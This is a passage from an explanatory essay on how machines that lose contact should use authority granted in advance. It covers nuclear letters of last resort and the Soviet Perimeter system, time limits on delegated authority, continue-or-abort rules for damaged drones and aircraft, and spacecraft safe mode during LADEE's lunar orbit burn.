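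If the list is roughly right, the letters can delegate authority in very different ways. An order to retaliate is a fixed plan, at least in outline, while "use your own judgement" gives the captain almost unlimited discretion. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) calls writing the letters one of a new prime minister's most important tasks, but Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that they are far less important than people assume.

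### The Soviet Perimeter system

Journalists often describe the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", as a machine that could start a nuclear counter-attack by itself. Its main equipment is a set of rockets that, once in flight, send the launch order by radio directly to missile silos, so the order can get through even if an attack has destroyed the command posts in between. According to Missilery.info, the Soviet government ordered the system's development in a decree of 30 August 1974.

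The rockets transmit an order, but somebody or something must issue it first. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the authority to do so passes down:

1. In peacetime the nuclear forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the leaders confer and may send a *preliminary command*. It opens the channels for a launch order but does not order a launch.
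3. The General Staff, the central military command, then waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders may then order a launch or decide against it.
4. A reserve command post may issue the launch order if the leaders have sent the preliminary command, explosions have been confirmed, and the post has established that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post are gone.

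People staff the reserve post, and the dispute is about how much they decide. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, brought the system to public attention in a newspaper article in 1993. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, he claimed that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or otherwise out of action. He pointed to a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Such a test can show that the equipment works, but tracking data alone cannot show whether a person or a computer would give the order in a war. The Independent reported that other specialists at the time considered his theory unlikely but not impossible. The Moscow Times (2020) repeated the claim that the system could launch automatically.

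Podvig cites Soviet documents that support a more limited account. In the 1980s, officials discussed an automatic mode that they would turn on in a dangerous period, after warning the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated in that mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch. Podvig says that exactly how much freedom the crew had to act is unknown, and that Russia's current procedures may differ in some respects from the Soviet ones.

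The better-supported account also has limits, because accounts that look independent may rely on the same man, Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. Podvig takes the conditions for the reserve post partly from a book by Yarynich, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* points out that Yarynich was also the main source for a well-known Wired article.

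Requiring several conditions reduces the risk of a mistake, but perhaps by less than it appears. Suppose the chance of a false report of explosions in a tense month is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a false report that the leaders are gone is the same. If the two errors are independent, they occur together once in a million such months. But a single event, such as the failure of a shared communication centre, might produce both. If the chance of that is only 1 in 50,000, it is still 20 times as likely as two independent errors. No test programme could confirm that a system met the Soviet designers' goal, which Podvig reports was to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

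| Arrangement | What happens if no order comes | Error that the design tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | The crew turns back | A genuine order to attack goes unheard |
| British letters | The captain makes checks, then opens the letter | The captain follows an order from someone who can no longer change it |
| Perimeter, on the better-supported account | A crew may order a launch if the other conditions hold | The crew misjudges false or incomplete evidence |

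### Arguments for and against deciding in advance

People who decide in advance can compare options, ask for advice and rehearse the plan. A duty officer under attack can do very little of this. Deciding in advance also leaves the choice to people who hold public office and can be asked to justify it. JPL's engineers had both advantages when they planned Cassini's braking burn. British prime ministers make poorer use of them when writing their letters, because they write alone, soon after taking office. Officials destroy old letters unopened, so voters and Parliament can never judge what a prime minister ordered.

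According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, Yarynich made a less obvious argument for advance authority: he saw Perimeter as a buffer against hasty decisions based on unverified information. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them have a reason to launch on the first warning. If they know that others can retaliate after their death, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. This is plausible, and it fits the two-step procedure that Podvig describes. But the benefit depends on the reserve post staying inactive through every false alarm, because Perimeter reduces the risk of a hasty launch by leaders while shifting part of that risk to a crew with worse information.

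The main argument against granting authority in advance is that circumstances change after the decision. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this problem for patients who leave written care instructions. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that such instructions should bind carers after the patient develops dementia, because they express the patient's own view of a good life. Rebecca Dresser replied that people seldom know enough about their future condition to decide well, and that old instructions may harm the interests of a patient who now seems content. Someone with a durable power of attorney can meet part of her objection because they see the present facts. Giving a machine more discretion helps in the same way only if it judges unfamiliar situations well, and those are the situations operators have the least evidence about.

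An order may also lose its purpose. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it can be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. The intention may prevent an attack, but once deterrence has failed, retaliation only kills more people. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, seems to have felt this conflict. The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* reports that he favoured firing as an absolute last resort, but would have regretted it. Secrecy partly resolves the conflict, because an adversary who cannot read the letters has to allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has forbidden it. The automatic mode discussed in Moscow would have removed the freedom to deter without retaliating, since the point of announcing it was to convince the adversary that retaliation was certain.

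Granting authority in advance can also make it unclear who is responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control the machines' behavior well enough to deserve blame for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

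Their proposal ensures that someone will answer for the result, but signing does not help that person foresee what the machine will do. Accepting blame for the unforeseeable is closer to insurance than to control. This hardly matters for a fixed plan, which the signatory has read, but it matters a great deal for a machine with broad discretion that has been out of contact for a month. Accepting responsibility in advance is therefore reasonable only when the authority is narrow enough for the signatory to understand what it permits. Designers and maintenance staff remain responsible for their own mistakes, and an operator who releases a machine with a known fault cannot shift the blame to them.

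### Expiry and narrow scope

Giving advance authority a narrow scope and an expiry keeps much of its benefit and leaves fewer unforeseen situations in which it might apply.

A simple model shows how the time limit should depend on the stakes. Suppose that an action brings a benefit *b* if the circumstances are still those the operator expected, and does harm *h* if they have changed. Changes occur at random, after a time *L* on average, and the machine cannot detect them. After *t* days without contact, the chance that nothing has changed is e^(−*t*/*L*). The action is worth taking only while

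*b* e^(−*t*/*L*) > *h* (1 − e^(−*t*/*L*))

which means

*t* < *L* ln(1 + *b*/*h*)

If circumstances change every ten days on average, and a mistaken action does as much harm as a correct one does good, the authority should expire after about a week. The limit falls to less than two and a half hours if the mistake is 100 times as bad, and rises to 24 days if it is a tenth as bad. When the possible harm is very large, doubling it roughly halves the acceptable time. Evidence collected on board can justify a longer limit, but only if it would reveal the changes that would make the action a mistake.

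How long authority granted in advance should last depends more on the harm a machine could do than on its distance or the quality of its software. Voyager's stored programme can run without expiry because it endangers nobody, but an armed machine needs a short time limit even if it works perfectly. Some rules on mines already follow this principle, as do permissions for AI agents that lapse after a set time.

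An expiry should take effect before the point of no return. If permission for a 35-minute braking burn ran out after ten minutes, the engine would stop at about the worst possible moment. So the machine should begin an irreversible step only if its authority covers the whole step. The American bombers' authority to fly towards the target expired at a place, the turning point, while the crew could still go home. A limit based on place or number of actions can also work when a fault has stopped the clock, provided the machine can still determine its position or how many actions it has taken.

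When a machine's authority to pursue its mission ends, it still needs permission to reach a safe state. In the cases on stranded cargo, the duty to look after the goods similarly outlasted the contract to carry them. A cargo drone whose permission has lapsed should make no more deliveries, but it must still be allowed to fly to a clear field and land. A ventilator's whole mission is to protect the patient, so no expiry should switch it off while a patient depends on it.

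Expiry also lets an opponent stop the machine by jamming the renewals. This is acceptable if the machine's inaction is harmless, but a system that protects people needs a second way to receive renewals or a longer time limit. Operators may also find renewals tedious and let a computer send them, but then the renewals are no better evidence about the people in charge than an automatic heartbeat is. At least some renewals should therefore require a decision by a person who has seen a recent report on the machine and its surroundings.

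## Continue or abort: the decision for a damaged system

If a fault appears during loss of contact, a machine that is still authorised to continue has to compare the risk of breaking down if it carries on with the risk of breaking down while turning back, since an abort also takes time and strains damaged equipment.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the chance of losing the system if it continues, and *a* the chance of losing it during an abort. Let *M* be the cost of a failed mission and *S* the cost of losing the system. Assume that the mission succeeds if the system survives and fails if it does not. The expected cost of continuing is then

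*p*(*M* + *S*)

An abort gives up the mission for certain and still puts the system at some risk, so its expected cost is

*M* + *aS*

Aborting is cheaper when

(*p* − *a*)*S* > (1 − *p*)*M*

The left side is the average loss that an abort prevents by protecting the system, and the right side is the value lost by giving up a mission that might have succeeded.

Suppose the mission and the system are worth the same and *p* is 0.7. If *a* is 0.1, the left side is 0.6*S* and the right side is 0.3*S*, so the system should abort. If *a* is 0.5, the left side falls to 0.2*S*, and the system should continue even though it will probably not survive, because turning back now offers little protection.

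The same rule has a form that is easier to remember. Abort when

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*) > 1 + *M*/*S*

The fraction compares the chance of surviving an abort with the chance of surviving the mission. If *M* equals *S*, an abort has to more than double the chance of survival. It triples that chance in the first example and raises it by only two thirds in the second.

The next table gives the chance of loss above which the system should abort.

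| Value of the mission | Abort is safe | Abort fails 1 time in 10 | Abort fails 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the system's value | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| Equal to the system's value | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| Four times the system's value | 80% | 82% | 90% |

*M* and *S* cover only what the machine can still save, not money already spent. A machine that would be useless after an abort therefore has a low *S*, however much it cost to build. This is why the probe at Jupiter should usually continue its burn, even if it is unlikely to reach orbit.

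### Take-off decision speed

Airline pilots settle this question before every take-off by working out a decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as braking, and still halt within the available distance. The regulations also define it as the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose its most important engine, continue, and still reach the required height in time.

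V1's older name, "takeoff decision speed", was simpler but misleading. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2011), American regulators replaced it with the longer definition in the late 1990s. A pilot who only starts to decide at V1 is too late, because the brakes should be on by then. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) therefore requires manufacturers to allow for the time a pilot needs to recognise an engine failure and react. If an airliner gains 4 knots every second and the pilot needs one second to react, an engine failure 2 knots below V1 is already a reason to continue.

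In the basic rule, *a* rises sharply at V1 because the remaining runway becomes too short to stop on, while *p* stays low because designers build airliners to climb with one engine out. The crew doesn't need to estimate either probability during the few seconds when it would matter.

V1 also guarantees no gap between the last moment to stop and the first moment when continuing is safe. If a runway is too short for this, the airline has to reduce the load. Few autonomous machines have such a guarantee. A drone crossing a wide lake may pass through a stretch where it could reach neither shore if one motor failed. Its operators can find that stretch on a map before launch and choose another route, but no onboard decision rule will help once the motor has failed there.

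### When the machine only suspects a defect

V1 suits a crew that can tell an engine has failed. On a longer mission, a machine may have only unreliable signs that something is wrong. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) works out when such a machine should abort.

In their model the machine is healthy, defective or failed. Failure is obvious, but the machine cannot observe directly whether it is healthy or defective. It has to infer this from signals that arrive at regular intervals, which in their drone example are a green or a red light. A healthy drone shows red 26% of the time and a defective one 90% of the time, so a single red light proves little. The software combines all the readings into one probability that the drone is defective, which may be called its suspicion. If suspicion starts at 5%, one red light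 raises it to 15%, a second to 38% and a third to 68%. A green light would then bring it back down to 22%. (These figures leave out the small chance that a defect develops between readings.)

In this model, an abort takes time, and the machine can fail before it gets home. The software also reconsiders at every reading, which improves on the basic rule of comparing aborting now with continuing to the end. The basic rule slightly undervalues continuing, because a drone that flies on for one more minute can still turn back, with one more reading to guide it.

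Sun and colleagues' Corollary 2 covers the simplest case, in which a defective machine is equally likely to fail in any minute, however long it has been defective. The best policy then has three periods:

1. Early in the mission, abort if suspicion is above a threshold.
2. In a middle period, abort only if suspicion lies within a band. Below the band the machine is probably healthy and should continue, and above it the machine should continue as well.
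3. Late in the mission, never abort.

Sun and colleagues attribute the upper edge of the band to the time an abort takes. A machine close to failure will probably fail on the way home, so turning back gives up the mission and does little to save the machine. Many existing rules require an abort as soon as a defect is confirmed, which cannot be optimal in this model.

The corollary allows the band to be empty, and the basic rule implies that it always is in this simplest case. Aborting improves the odds of survival most for a machine that is certainly defective, because that machine runs the highest risk in every extra minute. If even that machine should continue, so should one that is only suspected of a defect. Delaying the abort would not help a machine with a known defect either, since the way home gets no shorter. The policy therefore passes straight from the early period to the late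 one, and a confirmed defect can favour continuing only once the late period has begun.

The start of the late period is easy to calculate if the flight home takes equally long whether the machine leaves now or after finishing. Let *L* be the average time from defect to failure and *t* the mission time that remains. A machine with a known defect should abort only if

*t* > *L* ln(1 + *M*/*S*)

The table below uses 96 minutes for *L*, the average in the first setting of the drone study, with a 25-minute flight home and equal values for the drone and the mission.

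| Mission time left | Chance of getting home after finishing | Chance of getting home after aborting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 22% | 77% | Abort |
| 80 minutes | 34% | 77% | Abort |
| 60 minutes | 41% | 77% | Continue |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 77% | Continue |

The right decision switches from aborting to continuing when 67 minutes of the mission remain. With an hour left, a drone that has detected its own defect should continue, even though it is more likely than not to crash.

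This result depends on several assumptions. A defective machine must be more likely to fail than a healthy one, and its risk of failure must not fall over time. Worse signals must indicate a higher chance of a defect. An abort started later in the mission must take at least as long as one started earlier, and aborting must not change the risk of failure per minute. The last condition is doubtful for many machines. Turning back may reduce the load on a drone's weak motor if the drone can descend and fly slowly, or increase it if the drone has to fly home against the wind. The model also counts the mission as failed if the machine completes its work but crashes on the way back. That is right for a drone that stores its pictures on board, but wrong for one that transmits them as it flies.

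### The drone study

Sun and colleagues tested their method on a simulated fixed-wing drone that inspects power lines in the mountains, 8 kilometres from its base. The drone flies out for 25 minutes and inspects for 135, so the mission lasts 160 minutes before the flight home. The software decides once a minute whether to abort. A failed mission and a lost drone cost 2,000 units each.

They compared their policy with four alternatives. One aborts after a set number of red lights within a set number of minutes. Another aborts when a cautious estimate of the drone's remaining life is shorter than the time left in the mission. The third is the constant-risk policy of Corollary 2, and the fourth improves on it with a more realistic model of how defects begin. Unlike these four, their policy also tracks a defect's likely age. In the first setting, a defect that is 100 minutes old is about 20 times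 as dangerous per minute as one that is 10 minutes old.

The second setting has two equally common kinds of defect. One kind leads to failure after about half an hour on average, and the other after about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Each figure in the table is an average over 10,000 simulated missions.

| Policy | Cost, first setting | Drones lost | Cost, second setting | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
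| Count of red lights | 1063.0 | 19.8% | 1293.1 | 26.8% |
| Predicted remaining life | 1089.6 | 20.7% | 1248.6 | 29.4% |
| Constant risk | 1063.4 | 19.8% | 1295.2 | 27.2% |
| Constant risk, realistic onset | 1061.4 | 20.1% | 1294.6 | 27.1% |
| New policy | 1013.4 | 18.8% | 1116.4 | 24.6% |

The alternatives cost 5% to 8% more than the new policy in the first setting and 12% to 16% more in the second. A constant risk poorly describes defects that cause failure either soon or late. In the second setting, the risk from a defect can also fall as the defect ages, because a drone that has survived the first hour probably has the slower kind. When it does, one of the assumptions behind "never abort late" no longer holds, so the best policy may include a late abort.

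These gains come from simulations in which Sun and colleagues set failure rates artificially high, because at realistic rates most missions would have ended without any failure and the policies would have been hard to compare. An operator who loses one drone in a thousand flights would see a far smaller difference per flight. Sun and colleagues also designed the new policy with the same failure statistics that generated the test missions, whereas a real operator would have to estimate those statistics from few crashes.

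In a further test, the drone had three tasks worth 500, 300 and 200 units. Over 1,000 simulated missions, the new policy had a cost of 893.6, compared with 960.2 to 1028.7 for the alternatives. Only unfinished tasks count towards *M*, so the drone should abort more readily as it completes its work. At the start, *M* is half of *S*, so aborting is justified only if it makes survival more than 1.5 times as likely. When only the last task remains, that threshold falls to 1.1.

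*M* can also be small because other machines are doing the same job. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, studied survey drones that can report only by physically returning to base. In one of their strategies, every drone covers the whole area by a different route, so only one needs to return. Suppose one of three such drones is damaged, with *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.5 as before. If it were alone, it should continue. But if each of the other two has a 30% chance of being lost, there is only a 9% chance that both will be lost and the damaged drone's data will matter. The expected benefit of continuing falls from 0.3*M* to 0.027*M*, and the drone should abort. The 9% figure assumes that the losses are independent. Gaiewski and colleagues vary the routes to make them so, but one jammer or storm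 that covers the whole area could still disable all three drones.

### Harm to bystanders

On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS cargo plane came off just after the crew had raised the nose for take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, according to preliminary findings by the NTSB, the American accident investigator. Crews raise the nose at V1 or above, so it was too late to stop on the runway. The wing caught fire and the plane crashed. NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026) lists three deaths among the crew and 11 on the ground, and CBS News' *New video shows fiery moments engine separated from UPS cargo plane* (2026) later gave a total of 15. The guarantee behind V1 covers the failure of one engine, but not every kind of damage that can come with it.

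Most of the dead were not on the plane. The basic rule leaves such people out, since it prices only the mission and the machine. Let *B* be the cost of harming bystanders, *x* the chance of doing so by continuing and *y* the chance of doing so by aborting. The system should then abort when

(*p* − *a*)*S* + (*x* − *y*)*B* > (1 − *p*)*M*

The new term favours aborting if the route ahead crosses a town, and continuing if the route back does.

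When the calculation includes bystanders, sacrificing the machine in an empty place may be better than either continuing or aborting. Suppose the earlier drone, with *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.5 and *M* = *S*, has a town ahead of it, where one crash in 20 would hit somebody, and farmland behind it, where one crash in 100 would. A lake with nobody on it is directly below. The table gives the expected costs in multiples of the drone's value.

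| Cost of harming a bystander | Continue | Abort | Ditch in the lake | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Continue |
| 10 times the drone's value | 1.75 | 1.55 | 2.0 | Abort |
| 500 times the drone's value | 18.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Ditch |

The drone and its damage are the same in all three rows. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the last row is about right for a drone that costs $20,000.

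*Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a planned service that would include this third option. A drone would carry spare parts to an offshore wind farm in the North Sea. If something went wrong, it would fly home, and as a last resort it would deliberately crash into the sea to protect people and turbines. A drone carrying disaster relief supplies could not do the same, because it may not know of an empty place to come down and the aid workers may need it for further flights. Nagarajan and colleagues also point out that the preset responses of current drones do not necessarily weigh the aircraft's survival against the mission.

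If the formula puts a price on harm to bystanders, valuable enough cargo will justify almost any risk to the people below, who never agreed to it. Designers can instead set a limit on that risk, discard every option that exceeds it, and apply the basic rule to the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues give a similar aim for a drone's emergency software, which is to keep the risk to other people as low as possible while trying to save the aircraft.

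A limit also has weaknesses. When a motor fails above a city centre, for example, every option may exceed the limit, and the drone can then only choose the least harmful one. Some missions also protect people. If a drone is carrying blood for a patient who will otherwise die, aborting harms the patient, and a strict limit leaves that harm out. A limit is still the better rule for an ordinary parcel, because delivering it is not worth a stranger's life. When the cargo is blood, it makes more sense to give the patient and the people below equal weight, and to have the operator approve the trade-off before launch.

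### The value of waiting

Besides continuing or aborting, a machine that has lost contact can often hold its position and wait to see whether contact returns. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem about land. Suppose that damming a wild valley cannot be undone, and that people will know more about the valley's value in a few years. Arrow and Fisher showed that a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify building the dam now, because waiting lets people learn before they commit. Economists call the value of this chance to learn *quasi-option value*.

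Suppose that a machine is about to take an irreversible step that is worthwhile on average. Let *q* be the chance that the step is a mistake, *D* the damage if it is, and *r* the chance that contact returns in time for the operators to prevent it. If the machine waits, and then acts unless the operators forbid it, waiting improves the expected result by

*rqD*

The machine should wait if the expected benefit of waiting is greater than the harm from the delay. For example, suppose a step has a one-in-five chance of being a mistake, a mistake does twice as much harm as a correct step does good, and contact has an even chance of returning. Waiting is then worth 20% of the benefit of a correct step (0.2 × 2 × 0.5). A similar argument applies to AI agents that can ask a person before they act.

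*r* falls as the silence goes on. Suppose that 90% of losses of contact are temporary, lasting ten minutes on average, and the rest are permanent. At first, the chance that contact returns within the next ten minutes is 57%. After half an hour of silence it is 20%, and after an hour it is about 1%. If each ten minutes of delay takes away 5% of the step's benefit, the machine in the example should wait for about 40 minutes and then go ahead, provided its authority has not expired. If no reply can arrive before the deadline, as with the 35-minute burn at Jupiter, *r* is zero from the start and waiting has no value.

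Arrow and Fisher's argument supports choosing the action that leaves the other one open, which may mean continuing even when there is doubt. A drone on its way out can still turn back a minute later, so flying on is often the reversible choice. Halfway through a braking burn, stopping is the irreversible choice, and some spacecraft have aborted when they should have continued. For an armed drone, firing is the irreversible act, so the argument supports holding fire.

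Waiting also uses up the time that an abort needs. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) addresses this problem for humanoid robots that perform acrobatics. The robot continues its manoeuvre as long as its software predicts a good enough chance of success. Otherwise it aborts and tries to stay upright, and if that looks unlikely to work, it falls in a way that limits the damage. It can also switch to this protective fall if an abort starts to go wrong. A stricter threshold for continuing makes the robot abort sooner, which gives it more time to recover but also interrupts more manoeuvres that would have succeeded.

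Satellite operators face the same trade-off when another object may be on a collision course. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) uses simulated warnings to compare a policy optimised for early decisions with a fixed risk cut-off. The optimised policy used less propellant at every cost setting tested. But it moved the satellite less often in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones, so part of the saving came from reduced protection.

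### When the machine misjudges its own condition

All these rules need an estimate of *p*, which the machine has to produce with equipment that may also be damaged. Sensor errors matter little if the designers know how common they are. When Sun and colleagues raised the share of false red lights from 5% to 30%, the cost of their policy in the first setting rose by only 2%. The same increase in the share of missed defects raised it by 1.5%. In each test the policy had the correct error rates, so it gave less weight to a poor sensor. An older type of abort rule counts the shocks a machine has suffered and assumes that it detects every one. Luo, Xing and Levitin (2025) make a similar correction to this rule in *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection*, by allowing for shocks that the machine misses and for shocks that never happened.

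Unknown errors are much more dangerous. If the drone's warning light is stuck on red, the software treats each reading as fresh evidence. Five red readings then raise its estimated probability of damage from 5% to 96%, although the same broken sensor produced all five. A light stuck on green is worse, because within a few minutes the software calculates that the drone is almost certainly healthy, whatever its real condition.

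A partial remedy is to have the software consider that the sensor may have failed. With an initial 1% chance that the light is stuck on red, five red lights raise the estimated probability of a defect to only 72%. After 20 red lights in a row, it falls to 37%, because a working sensor would probably have shown green at least once, even on a defective drone, so the unbroken run of red suggests a stuck sensor.

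Uncertainty about *p* does not by itself change the decision. Both sides of the basic rule are linear in *p*, so a machine that assigns equal probability to *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9 should act as if *p* were 0.7. Uncertainty does make further information more valuable, which strengthens the case for waiting or testing. Consistent errors in one direction, however, lead to wrong decisions. For example, if the true value of *p* is 0.7 but a damaged sensor suggests 0.4, a machine with *M* = *S* and *a* = 0.1 will continue when it should abort.

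Some software predicts directly whether a damaged craft can still complete its plan. *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts whether a spacecraft travelling between the Earth and the Moon can still arrive on schedule after temporarily losing engine power. In 217 of 750 test outages, the craft could not. When the network scored one recoverable and one unrecoverable outage, it ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time. The designers set the threshold so that the network would classify at most 5% of the unrecoverable outages in a separate set of examples as recoverable. About 17% of outages in flight are expected to be unrecoverable. At that rate, if the network correctly identifies nearly all the recoverable outages, about one in 100 of its predictions that a craft can arrive on schedule would be wrong.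 That is very good performance on outages like those in the tests, but it does not show how the network would respond to a kind of damage that its designers never simulated.

Software can also update its estimate of how quickly a machine is wearing out as measurements arrive during the mission. In *Optimal condition-based parameter learning and mission abort decisions*, Yang, Ma and colleagues combine these estimates with the decision to abort. This helps if the designers guessed the rate of wear wrongly, but not if the sensor that measures the wear has failed.

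Designers can protect the calculation more easily than the measurements. Sun and colleagues' software needed nearly six hours to work out its policy, but it does this before the flight, so in the air the drone only has to update its estimate of its own condition and look up what to do. Airlines go further and remove most of the judgement. They commonly tell crews to abort a takeoff above about 80 or 100 knots only for a few serious problems, such as a fire or an engine failure, and to continue if they see a minor warning light. Crews therefore need stronger evidence to abort as aborting becomes riskier, which makes a false alarm from a faulty sensor less likely to cause an accident.

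If there is time, a machine can test what it can do instead of relying on what its sensors report. A drone that detects a possibly weak motor could climb 20 metres above an empty field before it crosses a town. If it climbs normally, the motor is probably strong enough, even if a warning light is on. If it cannot, it can land in the field.

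## Spacecraft: safe mode and the events that must be completed

Stopping is easier for a spacecraft between planets than for a drone, because the spacecraft has nothing to hit and keeps coasting even if most of its equipment is off. When something goes wrong, it can usually suspend its work, secure its power supply and wait for instructions. Engineers call this *safe mode*, and for most of a mission it does little harm beyond lost time. A few steps, above all the burn that puts a craft into orbit, cannot wait, so engineers put completing them ahead of stopping.

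### What safe mode does

Morgan and JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's standard practice, describe much the same procedure:

1. The software cancels the stored commands that the craft was carrying out.
2. It switches off the instruments and anything else the craft can do without.
3. It turns the craft to a direction that keeps its temperature safe and, on a solar-powered craft, its panels in sunlight.
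4. It changes to a slow data rate and usually to an antenna with a wide beam, which works even if the craft points some way off Earth.
5. It waits for commands.

When these aims conflict, JPL puts the safety of the hardware first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to transmit third. Receiving ranks above transmitting because controllers can still try to repair a craft that cannot transmit, but can only monitor one that cannot receive commands.

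A craft should be able to stay in safe mode for about two weeks. NASA's *Initialization*, part of a handbook on flight software, bases this figure on the usual interval between contacts, so that one missed contact does not become an emergency. JPL also uses the two-week limit to decide which faults to leave to software, which responds only if a fault needs action within two weeks or if a response from the ground is impractical. In Morgan's example from Cassini, if a valve failed to close after a routine increase in tank pressure, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning reached Earth.

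Safe mode is the right default in cruise because a false alarm wastes a few days of work, while an untreated fault may lead to the loss of the craft. The software can therefore react to fairly weak evidence, provided that entering safe mode by mistake does no harm, which JPL requires. It also does not have to find the cause of the fault, because people on the ground can do that later, with years of records for comparison.

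But safe mode is itself a complicated manoeuvre, and it can fail. NASA lost a small satellite called Lewis soon after its launch in 1997. NASA's investigators blamed a flawed safe mode, which the operators had relied on without proof that it worked. After Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, its engineers discovered that a solar flare could corrupt every copy of its file system, which the craft might need to enter safe mode. Partly for such reasons, when software fails to restart, NASA wants each new attempt to use less stored information, because that information may be causing the failure.

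### Events that cannot wait

A *critical event* is a mission step that the craft must complete on time without help from the ground. During such an event, JPL puts finishing the step ahead of the spacecraft's safety, then returns to its usual priorities. A craft that misses its only chance to enter orbit may be of no further use, even if it still works perfectly.

Under NASA's handbook, the software should also restore whatever functions the event needs, for example by switching to a spare part, and then complete the event in time. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) describes simulations of one possible cause, a propellant leak, in which the craft began to spin and its protective software then prevented it from stabilising itself.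 Nobody knows whether this happened, but NASA concluded that fault responses should not interrupt critical activities.

A short calculation shows why a response that is valuable in cruise can be harmful during a burn. Let *f* be the chance that the response starts by mistake during the burn, and assume that this loses the mission. Let *g* be the chance that the real fault occurs during the burn, and *s* the chance that the response then saves a mission that would otherwise be lost. The response does more harm than good if

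*f* > *gs*

Suppose a thruster leak occurs once every 1,000 days on average. The chance of one during a four-minute burn is then about 1 in 360,000. If the leak detector gives a false alarm in one burn out of 1,000, the response is 360 times as likely to ruin the mission as to rescue it, even if it always works against real leaks. If the response is to enter safe mode and miss the burn, *s* is close to zero anyway.

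For faults that the burn itself causes, however, designers need good estimates of both *f* and *g*, because an engine is far more likely to break while running than its average failure rate over a long cruise suggests, and its vibration also makes false alarms more likely. These estimates are hard to obtain for an engine that may fire only a few times in its life.

### LADEE's burn into lunar orbit

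LADEE was a small NASA craft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust. On 6 October 2013 it had to fire its main engine for about four minutes so that the Moon's gravity could capture it. A late start would have used extra propellant and left less for science. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, by Cannon, Berg and colleagues, gives the extra propellant needed for each delay.

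| Delay | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | It still meets most of its scientific aims |
| 10 minutes | It meets many of them, but is not a full success |
| 15 minutes | It meets only the minimum |
| 20 minutes or more | It fails |

In cruise, a fault would have sent LADEE into safe mode, which would have turned it away from the direction needed for the burn. The team therefore set most automatic responses to only report a fault on the operators' screens. They also reviewed the remaining protections one at a time. The table shows some of the changes.

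| Condition | Usual response | Response for the burn |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a leaking thruster | Close the valves | None |
| Craft points more than 10 degrees off course during a burn | Give up control of the burn | Allow an error of up to 180 degrees |
| Low battery voltage | Switch off some equipment | Keep the equipment needed for the burn on |
| Power-control program stops responding | Reboot the computer | Report it |
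| Program that works out the craft's orientation stops responding | Report it | Reboot the computer |

The last change made the response more drastic, but a craft cannot carry out a useful burn if its orientation is unknown, which justified the interruption of a reboot. The second change was the boldest. The largest possible pointing error is 180 degrees, so setting the limit there effectively removed it, and the software would have let the engine fire in almost any direction.

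LADEE could do this partly because it was close enough to Earth for people to take over some of the work that the software had stopped doing. How much they could do depended on the time left, so the team divided the event into six phases. Before they changed the settings, the normal responses applied. For some time afterwards, they could take their time investigating a fault, as long as they did nothing to endanger the burn. Then LADEE passed behind the Moon and had to rely on its few spare parts. It was due to reappear only five minutes before the burn, so for this phase the team had stored corrections on board for a handful of recognisable faults and could start each correction with a single command. During the burn itself, there was almost no time for diagnosis. After the burn, the normal responses applied again.

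The team also prepared for a reboot, which some faults could still trigger. The first program to run after a restart normally put LADEE into safe mode. For the burn, the team substituted one that would switch on the necessary equipment, turn the craft to the burn direction and wait for a command from Earth to start the engine. They put this program in a separate copy of the start-up software and left the original untouched, because a reboot in the few hours around the burn was unlikely, while a mistake in the original could have destroyed the craft months later.

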